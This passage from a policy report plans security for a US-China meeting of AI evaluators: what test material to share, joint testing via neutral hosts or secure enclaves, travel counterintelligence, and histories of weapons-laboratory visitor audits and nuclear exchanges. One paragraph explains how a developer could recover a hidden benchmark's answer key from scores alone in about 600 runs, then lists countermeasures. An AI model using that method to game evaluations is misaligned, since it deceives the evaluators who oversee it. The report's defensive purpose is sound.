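
So biological risk is near the top of Kimmel's list, while biological test content is among the riskiest things to share. The conflict is limited because officials can discuss a danger without discussing the test for it. They could compare how severe a result must be before a company has to delay a model, or who should be told about it, without revealing any test questions. Evaluators would find this harder, because they cannot judge a test's quality without knowing roughly what it contains.

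### What evaluators could share

The table below applies these rules and arguments to what the ten evaluators might bring. The limits are judgements about what would be prudent, and some are stricter than the law.

| Material | Is it public? | What a rival would gain | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmarks | Yes | Very little | Discuss freely |
| Results on openly released models | Often, and others can repeat the tests | A check on its own results; a hint of what US evaluators worry about | Share results that reviewers have cleared |
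| Statistical methods | Mostly | More reliable tests | Discuss freely, using invented data |
| Unpublished test questions | No | A chance to train models to pass; knowledge of what the test covers | Describe only the format and grading; keep the questions sealed |
| Capability elicitation methods | Partly | Better performance from its own models | Published methods only |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Partly | Ways to misuse models that still have them | Only weaknesses that are both repaired and published; report others privately to the developer |
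| Biological and cyber test content | Mostly not | Hazardous knowledge, or clues about defenses | Exclude; discuss only broad categories of risk and levels of severity |
| Facts about unreleased US models | No | The level and timing of US progress | Exclude |

The topics in the first three rows could easily take two days to discuss. Evaluators disagree about how to grade long answers, how many times to repeat a test, and how to tell whether a model saw the questions during training. These problems affect both countries, and their researchers can discuss them using published examples.

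Capability elicitation is the most difficult topic. If Chinese evaluators use weak methods, they may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, and its developer may then release it worldwide. Americans would benefit from helping them avoid that mistake, but any advice they gave the evaluators could also reach the developer, who could use it to build a better product. A reasonable compromise is to discuss only published methods, which are already available to both sides. An American can still help by pointing out which of these methods evaluators often neglect. That choice may reveal what works on American models, so the Americans should agree beforehand on which methods to mention.

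Safeguard weaknesses need a different approach because sharing them can be urgent. If a Chinese team finds a way around an American model's safeguards, the company that made the model would want to know at once. The team can tell the company directly, without describing the weakness to the others at the meeting. An American team could report a weakness in a Chinese model the same way.

Evaluators also have to decide how much detail to give about a result. A score reveals little, while a full transcript of a test shows every question and answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers this choice for companies that share their results with outside evaluators. Transcripts help the evaluators verify results and spot faulty methods, but can also reveal hazardous information. The paper suggests redacting what the evaluators don't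 need, giving the most dangerous reports only to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. Only redaction would be of much use at a meeting of rivals, because an American agency cannot easily inspect a Chinese institute's security or enforce an agreement there.

### Joint tests that hide their contents

Evaluators can learn more by testing something together than by describing their methods. Three designs would let them run joint tests while hiding some or all of the sensitive material.

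In the simplest exercise, the two sides agree on a published benchmark and an openly released model, run the test separately at home, and compare scores. Suppose the Americans get 62 percent on 500 questions and the Chinese get 55. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance would not usually produce a gap of 7. The two sides probably differed in their procedure, such as the wording of the instructions, the software or the grading. The evaluators can then spend an afternoon finding the difference.

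For a first meeting, it is better for the organizers to fix the instructions and settings in advance, so that both sides use the same ones. A gap between their scores then points to a difference in software or grading, which is fairly safe to investigate. If each side may use its own methods, the gap also shows which side is better at capability elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do. The lower-scoring side then learns that the other knows something useful, and will naturally ask what it is.

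This design fits the existing rules well because the benchmark and the model are both public, so neither side needs secret material. However, neither side can learn much from it about the most dangerous abilities, because good tests for those are rarely public. Developers may also have trained the model on the benchmark, which would inflate its score. The two sides could still compare methods, since both test the same model, but the score would be a poor guide to the model's real abilities.

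In the second design, each side gives its private questions to a neutral evaluation body in a third country, which puts them to an open model and reports the scores to both. The Americans and the Chinese never see each other's questions, but the evaluation body sees all of them, so both governments have to trust its staff and computers. Sending it unpublished American questions would also be an export, so officials would have to check whether a licence is needed.

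Joint tests have so far mostly involved friendly countries. Bucknall and colleagues mention a joint US-British test of OpenAI's o1 model and a 2024 pilot exercise in which an international network of AI safety institutes used the evaluation tools Inspect and Moonshot. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise in which the same network, under a new name, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea, so neither the United States nor China was on the list.

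Singapore's part covered nine languages. AI models judged how safely the agents had behaved, and people then graded the same behavior, with the models' verdicts available for reference. The researchers measured how often the agents passed and how often the AI judges disagreed with the people. They were more interested in problems of method than in ranking the models. That would also be a sensible aim for a US-Chinese test, because it lowers the stakes and neither side has to defend its own models. But the participants in this exercise were partners who were not trying to hide their tests from each other, so it does not show that a neutral host can keep secrets between rivals.

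The third design is meant to avoid the need to trust a host. A secured computer, often called a secure enclave, isolates a program so that even the machine's operator should not be able to see inside it. Both sides first check that the computer will run only the program they agreed on. One side then loads its encrypted test questions, and the other loads a model. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early proofs of concept suggesting that such environments can keep test data private, but they mention no trial between rival governments.

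Even a score alone can reveal a test's answers if someone can run the test often enough. Suppose a test has 200 multiple-choice questions, always in the same order, with four options each. A developer could submit a model that answers by position, change one answer at a time and watch whether the total rises. The developer would have the complete answer key after at most about 600 runs, without seeing a question. To prevent this, the two sides could limit the number of runs, shuffle the questions and round the scores. Members of the Open Skies Treaty similarly agreed in advance which sensors aircraft could carry on flights over one another's territory and how much detail those sensors could record.

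Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the score is surprisingly low, the model's owner can't read the transcript to tell whether the model is weak or the questions are badly written. The test's owner could include a few sample questions for both sides to inspect, but this would show only that the samples are sound. The two sides would also have to agree on whose hardware to use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure. For verification tools, they suggest developing the software openly and paying people to find flaws in it. That would help with the enclave's software, but the Chinese and American sides might still distrust each other's chips.

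## What happens before, during and after a meeting?

To enforce limits on subject matter, security offices brief Americans before they meet foreign scientists, restrict the equipment they carry, and question them afterwards.

Suppose the two-day meeting moves to Shanghai and still starts on Monday, March 1, 2027. One of the five Americans is now a Berkeley Lab scientist who tests AI models, and she flies out on Saturday, February 27. Shanghai is harder to secure than Berkeley or Geneva because the Chinese authorities have power over the phone network, the border and the hotel.

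### Approval and briefing

The scientist's trip request should reach the Energy Department's travel system by January 28. Berkeley can approve the trip, but under the 2019 version of the department's travel order, a senior department official had five business days to overrule the laboratory. Federal employees also had to attach the agenda and slides for any conference to their request under that version. The scientist works for a contractor, but she would be wise to attach them too, because they record what she had permission to discuss.

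The next step is a briefing from the local counterintelligence office, though she may not get one. Under an older Department of Energy fact sheet, all employees and contractors had to complete briefings before and after trips to sensitive countries. The 2019 order left them to the office's discretion, whether or not the traveler had a security clearance. Even compulsory briefings have not always taken place, so the organizers should ask for one for all five Americans rather than wait to be offered it.

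The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Program* (2004), the order that sets up this system, requires general training on how foreign intelligence services collect information, the signs of espionage, and what staff must report. The order appears to be still in force, since the department's directives page lists it as current. However, parts of it are out of date, such as its 30-day deadline for requesting indices checks.

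The scientist needs a briefing specific to this trip as well as general training. The counterintelligence officer should go through the list of delegates and explain what each one's employer would most like to learn. The officer and the scientist can then mark the closed topics on the agenda and practice declining questions about them. The officer needs time to prepare. In 2013, the Department of Energy's counterintelligence office at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, asked travelers for 45 days' notice, which for this trip would mean notifying the office by January 13.

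### Elicitation and how to decline a question

Elicitation works because most people want to help a colleague, correct an error or return a favor. The table shows how some common techniques might appear at this meeting.

| Technique | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A guest admires her paper and asks how she got the model to do so well | Thank the guest and point to the published methods |
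| Deliberate mistake | A guest remarks that Americans run each test only once | Let the mistake stand, or name a public paper that corrects it |
| Bracketing | A guest guesses that a private test has between 200 and 500 questions | Decline to comment on any number, even a wrong one |
| Trading | A guest confides an unpublished score and waits | Offer nothing in return, and report it later |
| Assumed knowledge | A guest mentions an American company's next release as if everyone knew the date | Explain that she never discusses companies' plans |
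| Shared complaint | A guest grumbles that developers give evaluators too little time | Agree in general, without naming a company or a month |

She can also ask why the guest wants to know, or say she would have to check with her office. Inventing an answer is a bad idea because the guest may be able to check it, and a false claim about test methods could lead Chinese evaluators to misjudge a dangerous model.

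Honest scientists also do all the things in the table, including praising papers, getting facts wrong and complaining about deadlines. The Hanford office told hosts that most foreign visitors come only for their stated purpose, and listed signs that a visitor might have an intelligence task. These included asking too often about matters outside the visit's subject, giving little information in return, wandering, and knowing much less than the rest of the group. Some of these signs would fit innocent members of a Chinese delegation. For example, a ministry official sent to supervise the evaluators might know little about testing and ask odd questions out of confusion.

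The scientist should base her answer on the topic, which is safer than trying to work out who is a spy. She then declines the same question whether it comes from a trusted coauthor or a stranger. She can mention anything odd when she gets home.

### Preparing a clean device

Berkeley Lab does not let staff take government-owned laptops or tablets to a country of risk, even to change planes there, unless they get an exception when the laboratory approves the trip. Its *Technology Use During Foreign Travel Requirements* explains that foreign governments have become more likely to track or seize the laboratory's devices, and that other national laboratories have seen a similar rise, but it gives no figures. The laptops Berkeley lends for travel are also government-owned, so the scientist would presumably need an exception to take one to Shanghai.

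*Taking Laptops on Foreign Travel*, from JLab, an Energy Department physics laboratory in Virginia, allows staff to take only designated travel laptops to sensitive countries. They can't take their ordinary laptop even if they have never used it for sensitive work. This is prudent because few people know everything on their computer, which can still hold deleted files, old e-mail attachments and saved passwords.

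To prepare a clean laptop, technicians erase the drive and install an operating system with the latest updates. They encrypt the whole drive, then record digital fingerprints of the software so they can check for changes later. They add only what the scientist needs, such as her cleared slides, some published papers and her travel documents. They leave off her e-mail archive, unpublished test questions, source code and the keys that give her access to companies' models.

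The scientist should protect her accounts as carefully as her files. If she logs in to her usual mailbox in Shanghai, the laptop may download years of messages within minutes and no longer be clean. She should use a temporary mailbox and turn off any feature that copies files or passwords from her other devices. Berkeley advises travelers to log out of password managers, clear stored passwords, and use only services that require a second proof of identity. A small physical key is better for this than a text message, which would pass through a Chinese phone network. Berkeley also tells travelers to give their laboratory account a password they use nowhere else, because someone may ask them to reveal it during the trip.

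The scientist should assume that the authorities can monitor hotel wifi, the conference network and mobile data. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the contents of her traffic from the local network by sending it through an encrypted connection to a server at home. It doesn't help if someone has already infected her laptop, because the intruder can read the screen before anything is encrypted. The Chinese authorities may also block the VPN, in which case she should wait until she gets home rather than use an unprotected connection.

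### Hotels, borders and inspection

Security staff treat a device as compromised if it has been out of the traveler's control. An intruder who has a few minutes alone with a laptop in a hotel room can copy the drive, attach a part that records typing, or alter the software that starts the machine. Encryption makes the copied drive useless without the password, but altered start-up software can capture the password when the scientist next types it. A room safe is little help because hotel staff can usually open it.

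JLab tells travelers to comply with all requests from border officers, ask for a receipt if an officer confiscates a device, and notify the laboratory as soon as they can. They should switch off any device that has left their possession, including a phone that an officer has taken into another room. Leaving it off keeps any software installed in the meantime from running and keeps the owner from typing more passwords into it.

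After the trip, technicians keep the laptop off the laboratory's network and compare its contents with the fingerprints they took earlier. They can find new programs, altered settings, signs of a physical break-in and connections to unfamiliar computers. Other things are much harder to find:

- Copying a drive may leave no trace.
- Malicious software can erase itself before the traveler gets home.
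- It can also hide in firmware, the built-in software of components such as the drive or the main circuit board, where wiping the drive does not remove it.

A clean result therefore doesn't prove that nobody touched the laptop, so the main protection is still how little it held.

There is little evidence on how often devices come back compromised. Kenton (2016), in *Laptops on Foreign Travel (LOFT)*, reported that equipment from the travel-laptop program at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, was involved in "security-related findings" every year. She gave no number, and such a finding could be anything from a foreign intrusion to a traveler's mistake. She also noted that the program must balance cybersecurity, technical support and export compliance, which sometimes conflict. For example, encryption protects a laptop, but some encryption software is subject to export controls.

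Clean devices can also be compromised if participants accept files. A document can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, and a USB stick can imitate a keyboard and type commands. Someone else could have infected the stick without the giver's knowledge. The scientist should decline drives and ask for a printed copy or the title of a published paper. If she needs a file, the other side can send it to the temporary mailbox, and technicians at home can open it on an isolated computer. If she must present from the hosts' computer, she can bring her slides on a cheap drive and leave it behind.

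### Precautions on the 2026 presidential trips

American officials took similar precautions when President Trump's delegation left Beijing in May 2026. They made staff and reporters hand over the badges and pins their Chinese hosts had issued, and collected the delegation's temporary phones, according to AFP's *Showdowns and spycraft on Trump-Xi summit sidelines* (2026).

After the November summit in Shenzhen, an Air Force One crew member collected the spare phones that White House staff had used, for officials to destroy or erase. The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*, citing a CBS correspondent on board, reported that journalists had to keep the phones they had used in China in signal-blocking bags until the plane landed in the United States. Many had left their usual phones, laptops and smartwatches in such bags on the plane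 throughout the visit, and they were allowed to use those devices on the way home.

A signal-blocking bag keeps an infected phone from contacting anything nearby, but it doesn't remove the infection. The journalists got their phones back after landing, so the rule protected the plane more than their newsrooms. The staff phones received more thorough treatment, which is the better model for the five evaluators.

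These precautions were for a president's delegation, whose communications are a far more valuable target than an evaluator's. But copying them with five basic phones and five loaner laptops would cost little compared with the flights. The evaluators should take the same precautions in Geneva as well, because the same Chinese delegates would be there, even though Berkeley's ban would not apply.

### Conduct during the meeting

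When Americans host, they should choose a room near the entrance and away from laboratories, with clean whiteboards and no connection to the internal network. Visitors wear badges that show they need an escort, and the escort goes with them to lunch and waits outside the restroom. Everyone, including the Americans, can leave phones in a locker outside. This removes a possible microphone and keeps the guests from feeling that the rule is aimed at them.

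In Shanghai, the Chinese side controls the room, and the Americans wear visitor badges and have escorts. The Americans should assume that someone can hear them in the meeting room, the hotel and the car. That makes it hard to confer privately if something unexpected comes up, so the team should decide in advance who answers which questions and who can end a discussion. One person, preferably not a main speaker, should be assigned to interrupt when the conversation strays, because it is easier for a colleague to say "let's get back to the agenda" than for a speaker to stop halfway through an answer.

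If the Chinese side proposes a new topic, the Americans can note it for a later meeting. They shouldn't approve it on the spot, even if it seems reasonable, because nobody has reviewed it. Changing the subject without permission could also violate the terms of a scientist's travel approval.

Notes record the technical discussion and preserve details that participants will have forgotten a week later. The note-taker should write down who asked each question as well as the answer, since the questions often reveal more than the answers about what the other side wants. But a notebook in a hotel room is as exposed as a laptop, so the team should wait until it gets home to write down suspicions about individual delegates.

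Social events are the weakest part of the protocol because people are tired, they may be drinking, and the agenda seems to be over. Refusing every dinner would be rude and lose much of the benefit of traveling, so the Americans should go in pairs and keep to the same topic limits. Two people can help each other out of awkward questions and will remember more of the evening than one.

Small gifts such as a book or a box of tea are rarely a problem. Federal employees may generally keep inexpensive gifts that a foreign government gives as a courtesy, but they should still report them. Electronic gifts can contain a transmitter or malicious software, so it is best to decline them politely or hand them to security staff without switching them on. The Department of Energy's counterintelligence order requires staff to report any request to carry a package or letter to the United States and mail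 it there. For meetings in the United States, the Hanford office advised hosts to check the contents before helping a visitor mail something abroad.

A video call avoids the risks of hotels, border crossings and dinners, but either side can record it and people outside the camera's view can listen. The organizer should admit only named participants. Speakers should join from a computer without sensitive files. They should also share a single window instead of the whole screen, where a message or file name might appear. The Energy Department's requirement to report professional contacts with people from sensitive countries applies wherever the contact occurs, so it is sensible to report on a call as one would on a trip.

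### The debriefing

The scientist flies home on Wednesday, March 3. If the counterintelligence office decides to debrief her, an officer asks her about the trip, ideally within a few days. The order requires the department's employees to cooperate in debriefings, and the 2019 travel order extended a similar duty to contractors. After a visit to Berkeley, officers would debrief the hosts and escorts instead.

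The officer will want to know who attended, whether anyone had been missing from the list of delegates, and which questions came up more than once. The order also names particular things that staff must report:

- requests for documents or information that seem unexpected or unrelated to the purpose of the meeting
- requests that make the employee uncomfortable or doubtful about their purpose
- attempts to get unauthorized access to classified or sensitive information
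- offers from abroad to pay for travel, even to a country that isn't sensitive
- substantive professional, personal or financial relationships with people from sensitive countries

The duty to report continues after the debriefing. Suppose the Shanghai engineer sends the scientist a friend request in April, asks for comments on a draft in June, and in September invites her to speak in Singapore with all expenses paid. She would have to report the invitation because of the payment. It is less clear whether she would have to report the earlier messages. A friend request doesn't meet the order's definition of a substantive relationship, which lasts for months or years and involves sharing private information or forming emotional bonds. But the order also lists professional contacts with people from sensitive countries as examples of possible elicitation, without requiring that they be substantive.

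The Department of Energy had already tried to eliminate this kind of confusion in an earlier restatement of its reporting rules, which it called "cleaning the slate." The rules exist because, as the Department of Energy (2001) told its staff, foreign intelligence services often build professional and personal relationships to obtain information. The scientist should therefore report the friend request too, which takes five minutes and doesn't accuse anyone.

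Debriefings are most useful when officers compare them, because the aggregation problem applies to questions as well as answers. Three guests could each ask a different American about one harmless detail, and only the combined accounts would show that the guests were trying to work out when a company would release a model. To find such patterns, officers should interview the participants separately, before their memories merge into a single story, and ask what the guests asked as well as what they were told.

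Under the order, local counterintelligence offices enter the results of debriefings in a shared database, so an analyst can also compare meetings at different laboratories. A delegate who was a university researcher in Shanghai might attend a meeting at another laboratory a year later while working for a different employer. If there are signs that classified information has reached a foreign power, the department must refer the matter to the FBI.

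Four of the five Americans may work for CAISI, and the order does not cover the Commerce Department. Their accounts of the meeting could go to a different office from the Berkeley scientist's, and nobody would see all the questions together. The organizers can prevent this by choosing one office to debrief the whole team, or by getting the two departments to agree beforehand to share the results.

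Debriefings also reveal a leak only after it has happened, and they depend on people to remember and admit what they said. The person who gave away the most has the strongest reason to leave it out. Officers are more likely to hear about mistakes if participants can report an honest slip without automatically losing permission to attend the next meeting. A quick report can still reduce the damage. For example, a company might change its plans, and evaluators can replace test questions they accidentally revealed.

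### Whose intelligence?

A debriefing also tells the US government about China. If the scientist reports that the Shanghai laboratory lacks computing power, or that its evaluators disagree with their ministry, she has supplied intelligence about a rival's AI program, even if the officer wasn't seeking it. The counterintelligence order gives protective reasons for debriefing travelers: to help future travelers and to analyze threats. But a single Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence now handles both intelligence and counterintelligence, so useful facts about Chinese AI would probably be passed on. This has precedent, since the CIA interviewed American scientists about their foreign trips during the Cold War.

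A security agency may see gathering intelligence through debriefings as one of the main benefits of holding the meeting, but a scientist who went as a colleague may see it differently. A Chinese evaluator who trusted her might have admitted that his laboratory's safety tests were poor. Once that remark is in a government database, she can't control who reads it, and if it leaked, he could lose his job or worse. Some scientists would rather stay away than put a colleague at risk. Others would attend but leave such remarks out of the debriefing, which makes it less useful for protection too.

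The Chinese side will expect the Americans to report back, just as Chinese institutes probably expect reports from their own delegates. This need not prevent a meeting, but it affects who comes and what they say. Beijing may choose politically reliable delegates over the best evaluators, send an official to watch them, or have them read from approved texts. Each would protect Chinese secrets but weaken the technical exchange.

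Organizers can reduce the problem by telling everyone at the start that both sides will report to their governments, so that nobody thinks the conversation is private. They could also ask the debriefing office to limit its questions to possible elicitation, security incidents and later contacts. That would reassure the scientists more than the Chinese delegates, who can't check what the office asked. Strouse and colleagues describe NIST's framework as more a security review process than an investigative tool, which may make CAISI a more comfortable host than a national laboratory. But Commerce security staff can debrief sponsors too, and a cautious Chinese delegate would have little reason to trust them to keep what they hear to themselves.

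## How well have these controls worked?

The weapons laboratories have often failed to follow their own rules on foreign visitors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined their records in 1988 and 1997, and both times found that most visitors from countries that security agencies were worried about had entered without a completed background check.

### Two audits of the weapons laboratories

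GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988) covered January 1986 to September 1987, when about 6,700 foreign nationals visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Of these, 222 came from communist countries, including China and the Soviet Union, and 675 came from other countries on the Energy Department's sensitive list, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. The auditors read the files of 818 of these 897 visitors, covering all those at Livermore and Sandia and a random sample of those at Los Alamos.

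| Indices checks, 1986–87 | Visitors from communist countries | Visitors from other sensitive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors in the sample | 181 | 637 |
| Check required | 176 | 77 |
| Completed before the visit | 6 | 14 |
| Completed during or after the visit | 51 | 17 |
| Never obtained | 119 | 46 |

Only 3 percent of the required checks on visitors from communist countries arrived in time to be useful. Los Alamos and Sandia accounted for 143 of the missing checks, and the responsible field office had never requested 138 of those. When staff did request checks, the intelligence agencies sometimes took more than six months to answer. In August 1986, Livermore's field office ruled that nobody from a communist country could enter until the results of their check arrived. Of the next 30 such visitors, two had completed checks, 15 got waivers, and 13 entered with neither.

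The laboratories admitted several people with questionable backgrounds, including three suspected foreign agents. Refusing a visitor did not always prevent contact with laboratory staff. The department turned away one person who, according to a federal official, was collecting information on nuclear weapons. He met laboratory staff elsewhere, got into another federal facility and, with the laboratory host's help, watched his own program run on a supercomputer.

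The department also had a list of 18 sensitive subjects that required approval from headquarters. The laboratories reported that one of the 818 visits involved such a subject, and GAO found at least 37 more. At Livermore, for example, eleven Chinese visitors had discussed inertial confinement fusion, a way of producing fusion, usually with lasers, that is also useful for studying nuclear weapons. Fourteen other visits concerned weapons-related subjects that the list had left out. Two Chinese visitors had come to discuss making parts for special cameras used in nuclear tests.

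Department officials replied that they relied mainly on security plans and on hosts' reports after each visit, and used indices checks only as a supplement. But the laboratories had prepared only 89 of the 248 required plans, and hosts had submitted about a quarter of the required reports.

Nine years later, GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) found many of the same problems. It covered 1994 to 1996, when visitor numbers were more than 50 percent higher than in the late 1980s. The last column below shows the figures for China. Its overall rate is based on 199 checks on 1,464 visitors, numbers that Government Executive (1997) took from the audit.

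| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries | Checks obtained | Share checked | Share of Chinese visitors checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% | 2% |
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% | 39% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% | 1% |
| All three | 5,472 | 892 | 16% | 14% |

Los Alamos and Sandia checked so few people because the department had exempted both labs from most of the requirement in 1994. Checks were expensive and slow, and the backlog had forced some visitors to cancel. Livermore had not asked for an exemption.

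GAO documented 13 people with suspected foreign intelligence connections who entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a background check. It could not confirm that any of them had harmed US security. About 4 percent of the checks the department obtained turned up derogatory information. At the same rate, about 180 of the roughly 4,580 visits without a check would have raised a concern. This estimate is rough because the laboratories did not choose whom to check at random and some Livermore visitors had still-valid results from earlier checks.

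Derogatory information about a visitor rarely led the laboratory to refuse the visit. More often, the laboratory assigned a stricter escort, shortened the visit or limited the subjects. The department accepted all of GAO's recommendations but thought the auditors overstated the value of background checks. It had a point, since a check cannot identify an agent who isn't already in the records. But when a check does find something, it gives the host a reason to take extra precautions.

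Laboratories also still seemed to miss visits that involved sensitive subjects. They had identified 72, but GAO examined 167 others and found numerous cases that seemed to qualify, including 16 visits to Livermore on inertial confinement fusion. The auditors picked these files by judgement, so their findings do not give an overall error rate. Laboratories relied on hosts to decide whether their own visits were sensitive, and usually nobody with technical knowledge reviewed the decision. Hosts said that most fusion research was published anyway, but department officials countered that a host could not know what a particular country still lacked.

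One laboratory left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway open to foreign visitors, and another put classified information in a newsletter sent to 11 foreign nationals. In November 1997 the Energy Secretary, Federico Peña, announced tighter security but said there was no immediate danger at any site, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reacts to Questions over Nuclear Security* (1997).

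### Exchanges with Chinese nuclear laboratories

During the second audit period, the same three laboratories were starting technical exchanges with China's nuclear weapons scientists. These exchanges are the closest precedent for a meeting of AI evaluators, because the two sides shared a safety problem and both had secrets to protect. The fullest account is Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges, so he knows them well but is not a neutral judge.

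Informal contacts came first. In 1990 a group from Los Alamos and the Energy Department visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Three of its five members worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were weapons scientists. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured all three American weapons laboratories. It also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, but the Energy Department refused.

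A formal program began that July, when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's part of the work, described the program's limits in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Projects had to concern nuclear arms control or nonproliferation, unless another topic was approved case by case. The State Department chaired a group of six government bodies that set policy and reviewed results. Each side had to contribute, and no American money went to China. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

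These limits were tighter than the laboratories wanted. Hecker had proposed including basic science and the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the topics to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. He complains that the Americans lost much of their contact with Chinese weapons researchers as a result.

The largest project, held near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the building, the material and the measuring equipment. The Americans brought sensors, a computer for displaying alarms, and accounting software. At a workshop in August 1997, Americans explained how their weapons scientists help the government decide which exports to control. Eighteen Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang, the academy's main site, to attend.

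China set limits too. The Americans suggested jointly analyzing ground vibrations from mining to help distinguish mine blasts from secret nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared that the data, combined with other information, might reveal how powerful those tests had been.

The United States gained an unusual view of a closed weapons program. Hecker's team concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident. AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, says that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. But the Chinese still withheld important information. While Hecker was visiting Mianyang in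 October 1994, his hosts' academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

China gained better methods for protecting nuclear material, which also benefited the United States because stolen material could end up anywhere. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors to American laboratories were less interested in particular weapons data than in how the laboratories trained people and connected experiments to computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. If he is right, some of the most useful knowledge China got from these contacts was not on any list of sensitive subjects.

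### The Cox report and the end of the exchanges

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats, chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate China's acquisition of American missile and space technology. The committee later extended its investigation to the weapons laboratories. Its public report of May 1999 concluded that China had obtained classified information on seven types of American nuclear warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*.

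The Cox Report also criticized the exchanges, in a passage quoted by Di Capua (1999) in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. The committee wrote that Chinese weapons scientists had used visits to collect intelligence and had misled the Americans about their aims. It also wrote that the visits helped China identify American scientists to target, and that people could talk outside the official meetings. The quoted passage does not identify any secret that China obtained through the exchanges.

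Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, answered that everyone involved had recognized the danger from the start and taken decisive steps to manage it, and that the committee had not discussed those steps at all. His paper was part of *The Cox Committee Report*, a wider critique from Stanford University by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). Hecker quotes their judgment that some important facts in the committee's report were wrong and some of its conclusions were unwarranted.

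A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a position between the two. According to Hecker, it found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons program. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also recommended assessing the value of scientific contacts before cutting them off.

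The political response outpaced these assessments. In March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later, the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist there. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted data to an insecure computer, but not with passing it to China. After months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him. The newspaper later conceded that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious. But Lee was an employee, so checks on foreign visitors would not have stopped him.

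The exchanges stopped in 1999. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government ended its dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories. The public record shows no failure of the exchanges' own controls, but the controls also produced no evidence that could persuade skeptics in Congress or the public that the program was safe.

### What resumed

By 2004 both sides were interested in starting again, and the head of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency wrote to say so. The general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research wanted a second letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Hecker's Chinese contacts told him the wording mattered so much because many people in China had believed the Cox report and concluded that their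 celebrated weapons scientists were copyists.

The weapons laboratories' program never resumed in its old form. *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (Nextgov, 2014) reported that Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear arms, had proposed restarting it with less sensitive activities that both sides considered useful. Hecker says there is essentially no technical cooperation on nuclear matters today.

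Civilian cooperation between the United States and China recovered much better. The two countries held a second joint demonstration on protecting nuclear material in 2005, according to Pacific Forum. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive sources. In 2011 the governments signed a Department of Energy memorandum of understanding for a nuclear security training center in China, which opened in 2016.

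Some contact with weapons scientists continued through a university after the official program ended. After moving to Stanford University, Hecker organized workshops in Beijing on nuclear terrorism and North Korea's nuclear program. Many of the Chinese participants came from the institute that models China's warheads. American laboratory experts also took part, and both sides briefed their governments.

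China's weapons institutes also worked with Russia's. Hecker traces this cooperation from the early 1990s to at least 2020, and much of it involved science relevant to weapons. He found few signs that they discussed the security of nuclear material, the subject the Americans cared about most.

### Changes in the rules since 1999

Congress reacted to the scandal in October 1999 with a law requiring a completed background review before a citizen or agent of any country on the sensitive list could enter a weapons laboratory, except for areas open to the public. This requirement was incompatible with the 1994 exemption for Los Alamos and Sandia.

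The department loosened its rules again in 2010. *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments* (Poneman, 2010), a memo from the deputy secretary, ended the requirement to complete indices checks before most visits by nationals of sensitive countries. The change applied to open and lightly protected areas, as long as visitors would not see sensitive information. The 1999 law kept the requirement in place for lightly protected areas of the weapons laboratories, but the memo allowed FBI agents posted there to run the checks on the spot, which shortened the wait. The memo also ended annual reviews of long-term visitors' passports and visas.

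Poneman wanted to remove unnecessary administrative burdens and make international collaboration easier. His memo contained no figures on what the checks had caught or how long they had delayed people.

Policy changed direction again in 2019, when the department barred its employees and contractors from joining talent recruitment programs run by countries of risk. It then introduced the risk matrix for sensitive technologies. The bar on the weapons laboratories followed in December 2024, and the current order requires completed checks for Chinese nationals even at open laboratories such as Berkeley.

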